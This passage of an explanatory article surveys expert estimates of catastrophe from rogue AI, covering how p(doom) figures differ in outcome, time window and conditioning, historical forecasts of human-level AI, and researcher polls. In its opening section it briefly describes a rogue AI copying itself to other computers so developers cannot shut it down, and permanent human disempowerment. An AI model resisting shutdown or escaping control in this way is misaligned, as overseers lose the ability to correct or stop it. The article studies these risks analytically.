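# How large is the risk from rogue AI? Expert estimates of when human-level AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe

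## What the estimates measure

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developers or users and that people can no longer correct or stop. Specialists have disagreed for more than a decade about how likely such a system is to cause human extinction or a disaster of comparable size. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Signatories did not have to give a probability, and individual estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99 percent, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear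 holocaust. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10 to 25 percent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median "superforecaster" (a generalist with an excellent record on short-range political and economic questions) gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute.

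People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The figures are not directly comparable, because the people who gave them had different disasters in mind, over different periods, and only some of them assumed that very advanced AI will exist.

All of the figures are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes that something will happen, from 0 percent (certain that it will not) to 100 percent (certain that it will). Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent is about as confident of it as of drawing the single red ball from a bag of ten. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but nobody has a record of civilisations that built advanced AI from which to count the survivors. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks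 from Artificial Intelligence*, and warn that their averages summarise belief, not real-world frequencies. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field who has offered an estimate of 10 to 20 percent, calls such numbers a "gut feeling".

These estimates have to at least obey the rules of probability, though some people doubt that such numbers mean anything. A person who gives human extinction a 10 percent chance cannot consistently give "extinction or permanent loss of control" a 5 percent chance, because the second event includes the first.

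### Rogue behaviour and misuse

An AI disaster could come about in two broad ways. One is misuse, in which an AI does what its user wants, such as helping a terrorist group design a virus. The other is a system going rogue, for example by copying itself to other computers so that its developers cannot shut it down. The technical effort to prevent AI from going rogue is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment in this sense does little to prevent misuse, because the user intends the harm.

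Many estimates mix harm from misuse with harm from misalignment. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate one category, "weapons and cyberattacks", for harm that requires a human to use the AI, and another, "dangerous capabilities", for harm that could come from misuse, misalignment or accident. They acknowledge that an AI that helps to synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Some forecasting questions separate the causes much more strictly. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two questions on the prediction site Metaculus that count a disaster only if an AI system behaved unexpectedly. They exclude disasters that a person ordered or that resulted from careless monitoring.

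The best-known series of polls, run by the organisation AI Impacts, has used both approaches. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked some respondents about catastrophe from "future AI advances", which covers every route, and others about catastrophe from "human inability to control" advanced AI, which comes close to rogue AI as defined above. So unless the person has said otherwise, a p(doom) of 10 percent means a chance of rogue AI of at most 10 percent.

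### The outcomes, from mildest to gravest

Definitions of "doom" vary at least as much. The mildest event in the recent studies, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (a survey from May and June 2026), is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues define "catastrophic" harm as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, so an expert could expect enormous financial losses and few deaths and still call the outcome catastrophic. Some less tangible harms, such as the collapse of democracy, also qualify. The category has no upper limit. On the severity scale in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, the top level begins at a million deaths and includes threats to humanity's existence.

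The 2022 tournament set a much higher threshold, defining a "catastrophe" as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's population but did so over several decades.

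Disempowerment means a lasting loss of human control over the future, which could happen without anyone dying. Grace and colleagues combined it with extinction in a single question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The tournament's organisers defined extinction as any fall in the world's population below 5,000.

Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" to cover both of these gravest cases. *Extinction of the human species* follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in applying the term to the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and to the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the simpler proposal that an existential catastrophe is simply the extinction of our species. By Bostrom's standard, the death of a tenth of humanity would not be existential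 if the survivors recovered, but a permanent takeover by machines that killed no one could well be. Such a takeover would not count in a question about deaths.

| Outcome | Window | Experts' answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | to the end of 2050 | 62% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm, from "dangerous capabilities" | 2025–2030 | 21.5% (mean) | Saeri and colleagues |
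| Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | to 2100 | 12% (median) | Hadshar |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | to 2100 | 3% (median) | Hadshar |

The last two rows are the easiest to compare because they come from the same tournament, nearly the same experts and the same period. Changing the outcome from the death of a tenth of humanity to the death of nearly everyone cuts the figure to a quarter of its size. Looser wording raises the figure. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked how likely advanced AI was to turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, and their respondents put the chance at about one in three. Amodei's remark that there is a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which gave Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) its headline, is looser still and hard to compare with other estimates because it specifies neither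 an outcome nor a date.

### Human-level AI under three names

Most estimates of the chance of catastrophe depend on when, or whether, machines match people at nearly all intellectual work. This stage has several names, which are defined by different tests.

In the AI Impacts surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions depend on what is feasible, so a robot surgeon that somebody could build counts even if no hospital ever buys one.

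HLMI and FAOL are similar by definition, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task, but survey respondents expect them at very different times. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that respondents in December 2024 gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2042, and FAOL the same chance only by 2098. A forecast for one therefore can't be used as a forecast for the other. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap a year earlier and say they do not know what causes it. People may picture physical work when they think of occupations, or may slip from considering what machines could do to considering what employers would adopt.

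Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most popular term and has the least settled definition. After the 2022 tournament, its organisers told participants to count as AGI any scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour, or in which AI transforms the world about as profoundly. They also asked about "transformative AI", which requires world output in some year to exceed 115 percent of the highest level in any earlier year. This is a different kind of test, because a laboratory could in principle reach HLMI without changing world output at all. The choice of test also affected the answers. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6 percent chance if AGI arrives by 2070, and a 3 percent chance if transformative AI arrives by then.

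### Conditional and unconditional probabilities

The word "if" in that last sentence marks a conditional probability, the chance of one event on the assumption that another occurs. An unconditional probability makes no such assumption. Suppose that a forecaster sees an 80 percent chance of human-level AI by 2100, and a 10 percent chance that it leads to catastrophe by then if it comes. Her unconditional probability of a catastrophe by this route is

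0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

A colleague might agree with her about how dangerous human-level AI would be, but give it only a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2100. His estimate of the risk would then be 1 percent, compared with her 8 percent. They disagree only about timing, but readers who saw the two figures side by side in a newspaper would think they disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

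The multiplication leaves out disasters that less advanced AI might cause. Forecasters can include them by adding the chance that human-level AI does not arrive, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that case. A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave estimates of this kind for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field). The forecaster put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40 percent, and the chance of a million deaths due to AI, including deaths in wars fought with AI, at 70 percent if superintelligence came and 20 percent if it did not. The total is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40 percent, and 12 of those 40 percentage points come from futures without superintelligence.

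Some estimates depend on conditions that are easily dropped when people repeat them. When Grace and colleagues asked how good or bad the long-run effects of HLMI would be, they told respondents to assume that it will exist at some point. The median answer of 5 percent for "extremely bad" effects therefore depends on that assumption, and even a respondent who doubted that HLMI would ever exist could have given it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is also a conditional claim. A reader could accept it and still think extinction unlikely because they expect governments to stop anyone from building it.

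The size of the effect varies. Among the tournament participants who answered the later questions, the superforecasters' median for extinction rose from 0.225 percent with no condition to 1 percent given AGI by 2070, and the experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. Part of the rise may come from wording, because the conditional question asked about human extinction without specifying AI as the cause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

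### Time windows and yearly rates

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". Compare someone who gives 5 percent by 2100. The first figure looks about twice as large as the second. To see how far apart they really are, one can convert each into a yearly rate. If the probability over *n* years is *R*, and the risk is the same every year, then

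yearly rate = 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/*n*).

A 10 percent risk within ten years is equivalent to about 1.05 percent a year. (It is slightly more than 1 percent because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the previous years.) A 5 percent risk by 2100, which is 74 years from 2026, is equivalent to about 0.07 percent a year, or one-fifteenth as much. If the first rate stayed constant, the total risk by 2100 would be about 54 percent.

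Probably few people who give such estimates believe in a constant rate, and the 54 percent should not be attributed to Hubinger. Someone might think that the danger is concentrated in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence, and that humanity would be fairly safe if it survived them. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures roughly fit this pattern. Given rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of an AI-related catastrophe at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. That works out at about 0.2 percent a year between 2030 and 2050 and about half as much afterwards. The yearly rate is best used to compare estimates that cover different periods.

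Converting estimates to yearly rates can also reveal a change of mind. According to the commentator Andrew Doyle, Hinton used to put the odds of extinction at roughly 10 to 20 percent within thirty years, which is 0.35 to 0.74 percent a year. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10 percent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Although 10 percent is the bottom of his old range, the shorter period raises the yearly rate to about 1.05 percent, well above the top of that range.

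Even careful writers sometimes misstate an estimate's time horizon. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which objects to the spurious precision of p(doom), quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030". The change more than doubles the implied yearly risk.

### Medians and means

A survey adds one more choice, which is how to boil many answers down to one. Suppose that ten researchers give these probabilities of catastrophe, in percent:

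0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 70.

The median, the midpoint of the ordered list, is 5. The mean, the sum divided by ten, is 16.4. One journalist could accurately report that researchers see a 5 percent risk, another that they see a 16 percent risk, and a third that four in ten see a risk of at least 10 percent. If the most worried researcher changed their answer from 70 to 99, the mean would rise to 19.3 and the median would stay at 5.

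Means are higher than medians in this field because answers cluster near zero, the lowest possible value, while some are much higher. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. The median better reflects what a typical respondent thinks. The mean gives more weight to the very worried minority, which is misleading if their fears are unfounded but useful if they have noticed something the others missed.

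Neither figure shows how far apart the respondents are. Ten people who all said 5 percent would produce the same median as the list above. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) converted the 2022 tournament's forecasts of AI extinction into yearly rates with the formula given earlier. He excluded seven forecasts of exactly zero, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident of survival. Among the rest, the mean was about nine times the median, and the yearly risk at the 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the risk at the 5th.

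## When transhumanist thinkers expected human-level AI

An unconditional estimate of the risk requires a view on when human-level AI will arrive. Many of the early estimates of that date came from transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and disease. They tended to predict early dates because they measured progress by the price of computing, which had fallen exponentially for decades, and expected machine intelligence to improve at a similar pace.

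### Matching the brain's computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did the best-known calculation. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot-vision programs do a similar job. A retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so a computer that matched the retina would have to perform

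1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by that ratio and got 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second for the brain.

He then compared the figure with the speed of a chess computer. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 trillion instructions per second when it played, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the figure, since Moravec had no independent measure of that fraction.

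To turn the figure into a date, Moravec estimated when that much computing power would become cheap. He expected the largest supercomputers to be powerful enough within a decade, but doubted that anyone would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what any person can do. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The computing power that a given sum could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. Moravec extended the trend and concluded that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s.

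The result depends heavily on the doubling time. By Moravec's account, a typical AI program in 1998 had about 500 million instructions per second and needed 200,000 times more, which is between 17 and 18 doublings. Computing power would reach that level in about 2016 if it doubled every year, in about 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and in about 2033 if it doubled every two years.

The jump from retina to brain is also shaky. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist and fellow transhumanist, objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (the exchange that opens with Hanson, 1998) that the retina is flat and highly specialised, whereas the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more in the same space. His rough estimate, based on the connections within the cortex, was 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's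 number. Moravec replied that his own figure could be wrong in either direction. Evolution might have packed the retina more densely than other tissue because vision matters so much, or less densely because the retina has to be transparent.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, also arrived at a higher number. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His best-known date is 2029. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes his prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by then, meaning that it will convince human judges in conversation that it is a person. Kurzweil gave no probability, but he was confident enough to make a public bet on the prediction in 2002.

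Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) estimated that matching the human brain would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. The lower figure is Moravec's. The upper one assumes that a computer would have to simulate every neuron separately. It is the rounded product of about 10^11 neurons, 5,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals per second per connection and 5 bits per signal. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

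A thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power moved the predicted date by only about ten to sixteen years, because a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings. Writers with very different views of the brain could therefore expect human-level AI in the same few decades. For the same reason, better neuroscience would have done little to settle the argument, which was about whether hardware was what AI lacked.

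The hardware forecasts have been fairly accurate. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, passing Moravec's estimate for the brain. The fastest supercomputers reached roughly 10^17 in the late 2010s, within the period Bostrom had predicted. Gaming graphics cards that sold for $1,000 to $2,000 in the 2020s can do close to 10^14 simple arithmetic operations per second. This is about what Moravec predicted, although he counted instructions, which are not quite the same unit.

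Human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware in 2005, and Bostrom noted in the same postscript that there had been no dramatic breakthrough. In a 2008 postscript, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent, all things considered. People sometimes quote his paper as a forecast of superintelligence by that year because its abstract outlines "the case for believing" that superhuman AI will come in the first third of the century, but the 2008 postscript explained that there was also a case against. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) called human-level AI "very likely" if science and technology keep advancing, but said its timing was difficult to predict.

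### The missing software

A computer as powerful as a brain can't produce human-level AI if nobody knows what program to run on it. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls McCarthy's joke that human-level AI would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

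The economist Robin Hanson raised a more specific version of this objection with Moravec in 1998. Moravec had cited chess, speech recognition and handwriting recognition as fields in which progress followed computer speed. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computing power was the limit there. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew about the world. Faster computers might do little for those problems, so progress in the fields Moravec cited was weak evidence about AI as a whole.

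Moravec answered that the researchers had misjudged their own problems. He said they had tried to copy conscious reasoning, when most human intelligence is unconscious and needs huge amounts of both computing and accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but maintained that under existing conditions computing power determined the rate of progress.

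He illustrated this with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each have an ordinary workstation and computing costs halve every year. Their machines reach human level in year 20. If the funders dismiss half the researchers and spend the savings on computers for the rest, the machines reach that level in year 19, and if they keep only ten researchers, in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time. Hanson pointed out that the model did not include how many discoveries were necessary, or how fast a given number of researchers with given machines would make them. Nobody had those numbers, so the model could be used to estimate when suitable hardware would arrive, but not when AI would.

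Moravec had a better answer to people who doubted AI because of its long record of failure. From 1960 to 1990, he argued, AI programs ran on machines that did about a million instructions per second, which he considered roughly insect level. Computers became far cheaper over those decades, but research groups multiplied and each had less to spend, so the power available to any one program hardly changed. Once that power began to double every year after 1990, programs started to read text and recognise speech. If he was right, the early failures were to be expected, but they would not show that hardware was the only thing missing.

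Bostrom also estimated when the software would be ready. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* argues that the problem must be soluble in principle, because human brains have solved it. His 1998 paper proposed that researchers find out how the brain learns, copy its learning rules and its structure at birth, and let the machine learn from experience as a child does. He thought there might be surprisingly little to copy. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, the region became sensitive to visual features. Blind people can use the visual cortex to read Braille. Such findings suggest that much of the cortex is a general-purpose learner, with no separate inborn design for each skill. Bostrom estimated that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, or by 2012, but called this "a wild guess".

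That date passed, and AI developed along a somewhat different path. Bostrom doubted backpropagation, a method that adjusts the connections in an artificial neural network to reduce its errors, because he thought it scaled poorly and was biologically unrealistic. Developers now use it to train the largest AI systems. But both he and Moravec were right to expect that machines would learn most of what they knew. Moravec also described makers training on large computers in one place, then copying the results into many smaller machines.

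David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind who examined the argument in 2010, agreed with the critics that finding the right algorithms was the main bottleneck and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide. He still put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. His argument depended only on AI arriving within centuries, which he considered a conservative claim compared with the decades most transhumanists expected.

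### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation, also known as uploading, is one way around the software problem. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, work out from the scan how its cells connect and behave, and simulate them on a computer. If the simulation were accurate enough, it would think as the original did, even if nobody understood how.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation that includes predictions people can test along the way. Armstrong and Sotala consider emulation one of the few routes to AI for which someone has made a convincing case that hard work would be enough. They call progress through labour and money "grind" and progress through new ideas "insight". People can forecast grind fairly well, as project managers do, but not insight. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to predict when a famous conjecture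 will be proved. Predictions of the form "computers will match the brain by year X, so AI will arrive by year X" treat AI as grind, usually without showing that it needs no new ideas.

Nobody knows how much detail a working copy of a brain needs. In 2005 the Blue Brain project, run by a Swiss institute and IBM, set out to simulate a small column of cortex with complex model neurons. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, two hundred times his own upper estimate and 200,000 times Moravec's. If the chemistry inside each cell also matters, the requirement is much higher. Sandberg later handled this uncertainty by having a computer draw possible values for the required detail, the growth of computing power and the progress of scanning and neuroscience, then work out an arrival date for each combination. The resulting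 dates span several decades. This range reflects the state of knowledge better than a single year does, but it is no more reliable than the ranges he assumed.

Enthusiasts for human-level AI expected much more from whole brain emulation than the field's leading researchers did. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 46 percent of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence chose emulation, compared with none of the respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors.

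David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, rejects the idea on philosophical grounds. He holds that a digital computer cannot bind its many separate operations into one experience, so a simulated brain would have no mind. Pearce expects superintelligence to come from enhanced biological people. His objection concerns whether an upload would be conscious and perhaps what it could do, but an unconscious machine could still outperform people at intellectual work. The objection therefore provides no basis for dating human-level AI as the surveys define it, nor does it alone give reason to think such AI would be safe.

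### Extrapolating the pace of research

Hanson preferred to ask how fast AI had been progressing. Over several years he asked experienced researchers he met how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past twenty years. In 2012 he reported that the typical answer was 5 to 10 percent of the way, usually with no sign of acceleration. Extrapolating from that rate, he concluded that human-level AI by this route was probably two to four centuries away.

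This method relies on what specialists know best, the recent history of their own work. But Hanson had asked only about a dozen people, and nobody can measure what percentage of the distance to human-level ability a subfield has covered when the remaining steps are unknown. The calculation also assumes that progress stays constant and that each subfield has to reach human level separately. If one general method improved many subfields at once, the old rates would be a poor guide. Moravec would have added that researchers who had spent much of their careers on weak computers had seen unusually slow progress.

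Hanson's long estimate applied only to hand-built AI. He expected brain emulation to produce human-level machines much sooner, perhaps within about a century, because it does not require anyone to solve all those subfields.

### Dates given on judgement

Other well-known predictions involved much less calculation. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. This range is more useful than a single year because readers can tell when to count him wrong. He thought superhuman intelligence could arise in several ways, including through computer networks that "wake up" and people who enhance their own intelligence.

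Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the most confident early forecasters. Around the turn of the century, the institute he had co-founded, then called the Singularity Institute, estimated that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He later abandoned the project and stopped giving dates. In a 2021 essay he criticised brain-based forecasts from Moravec onwards, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that the brain's computing power is a poor guide to when engineers will build human-level AI. He also wrote that naming particular years harms people's thinking. He remains very sure that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would be catastrophic, whenever it arrives.

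### How such predictions have fared

These dates may reflect the habits of the people who give them. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the year of 50 percent probability if the forecaster gave one.

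Armstrong and Sotala found that the predictions often differed by fifty years or more, but that many placed human-level AI a similar number of years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to make the work seem important but distant enough that few people will check the prediction.

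Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", or unexplained expert judgement, not whether the predictor was an expert. Moravec and Kurzweil therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction.

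Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54 percent among people who worked specifically on artificial general intelligence, 47 percent among futurists, 27 percent among other AI researchers and 13 percent among everyone else. The clustering remained after the correction, but it was much stronger in the groups closest to transhumanism. AI Impacts (2015) found a similar divide in a cleaned version of the data. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2030 for futurists and 2033 for researchers in artificial general intelligence, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. Only six of the recent predictions came from futurists, so their median is rough.

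These differences could arise even if everyone reasoned well, because people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it and to announce a date. AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people and found that about half of the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. Someone who reads only the public predictions will probably think that people in the field expect human-level AI sooner than they actually do.

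The data do not support the Maes-Garreau law, the technology writer Kevin Kelly's name for the theory that futurists expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected date of death. The theory also implies that older forecasters should expect a shorter wait than younger ones, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017 on a scale from −1 to 1).

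Moravec's predicted date for human-level AI moved later, although his method stayed the same. In 1974 he thought that a crash programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could build the necessary computer in about ten years. His 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". By the mid-1980s he expected sufficient power in a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030, and he has also given a date of about 2030 for a $1,000 machine. The date moved because his estimate of the brain's power rose a hundredfold, from 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second, and because he stopped assuming that someone would pay for a giant project. His date hardly moved after the 1980s, so it does not fit the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away.

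### The dates today

By October 2026 the earliest dates had passed, and several of the best known were only a few years off.

| Forecaster | Event | Date and stated uncertainty | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | Human equivalence | "perhaps by the next decade" | Passed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Brain-level power in cheap machines | 2020s | Roughly met |
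| Bostrom, 1998 | Brain-level power in supercomputers | 2004 to 2024 | Met |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Enough neuroscience to write the software | About 2012, "a wild guess" | Passed |
| Singularity Institute, around 2000 | AI beyond human level | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Passed |
| Kurzweil | Computer passes the Turing test | By 2029, no probability given | Open |
| Bostrom, 2008 | Superintelligence | Less than 50% by 2033 | Open |
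| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI | Somewhat over 50% before 2100 | Open |
| Hanson, 2012 | Human-level AI by existing research methods | Two to four centuries | Open |

The forecasts of computing power were much more accurate than the forecasts of what people would do with it. This would make sense if hardware improves through steady work while software needs insight. The gap also means that the accuracy of the hardware forecasts is no reason to trust the dates for human-level AI that people derived from them.

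Vinge died in 2024, before the end of the period he had predicted. Kurzweil kept his prediction of 2029 in a book published the same year. Yudkowsky still gives no year, and his 2025 book with Nate Soares calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence.

Bostrom has moved from asking when superintelligence will come to asking when people should want it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the arrival date as given and works through cases in which the technology becomes available at once or in 5, 10 or 20 years. His simplest model supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life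 expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. The threshold depends on the size of the prize. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the same formula would accept a risk of at most 33 percent.

More elaborate versions of the model let people wait while AI becomes safer, though others go on dying of other causes in the meantime. For many settings, Bostrom finds it best to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the real system to study. He tries starting risks from 1 to 99 percent and does not say which is right, so the 97 percent is not his p(doom).

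The calculation counts only the interests of people who are already alive. A 10 percent risk of extinction matters much more to someone who also cares about the generations who would never exist. Bostrom argued in 2003 that for such a person even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says the paper leaves out factors that would matter to an overall judgement. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom with a large influence on his thinking, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, writes that AI could kill him before he turns 65.

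## Polls of AI researchers on timing and catastrophe

Pollsters ask everyone on a list the same questions, including researchers who would never have volunteered a prediction. Most people on these lists don't reply, so polls still have a self-selection problem, though a smaller one than published predictions of when human-level AI will arrive.

### The Müller and Bostrom poll

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an influential early poll in 2012 and 2013. They sent the same questionnaire to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of a pair of Oxford meetings on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 answered.

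Müller and Bostrom asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts later used the same name but required the AI to handle every task rather than most professions, so its surveys should give somewhat later dates even if nobody's views had changed.

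| Group | Answered | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| Hundred most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
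| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

About one respondent in six said the chance of human-level AI would never reach 90 percent. The poll also asked about superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 75 percent chance within thirty. The most-cited authors gave lower estimates of 5 and 50 percent.

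For the question about catastrophe, respondents had to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point and divide 100 percent among five outcomes. On average they gave 18 percent to "extremely bad" (existential catastrophe) and 13 percent to "bad". The total of 31 percent is the source of the often-quoted "one in three". People from the artificial general intelligence conferences gave 72 of the 170 answers, and they thought existential catastrophe three times as likely as the most-cited authors did. The most-cited authors gave the two bad outcomes a combined average of 21 percent, or about one in five.

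The groups disagreed much less about timing. Their median dates for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI spanned only ten years. The combined figure for catastrophe therefore depends more on whom Müller and Bostrom invited than the combined date does. The most-cited authors probably best represent mainstream AI research at the time, but there were only 29 of them.

### Four surveys by AI Impacts

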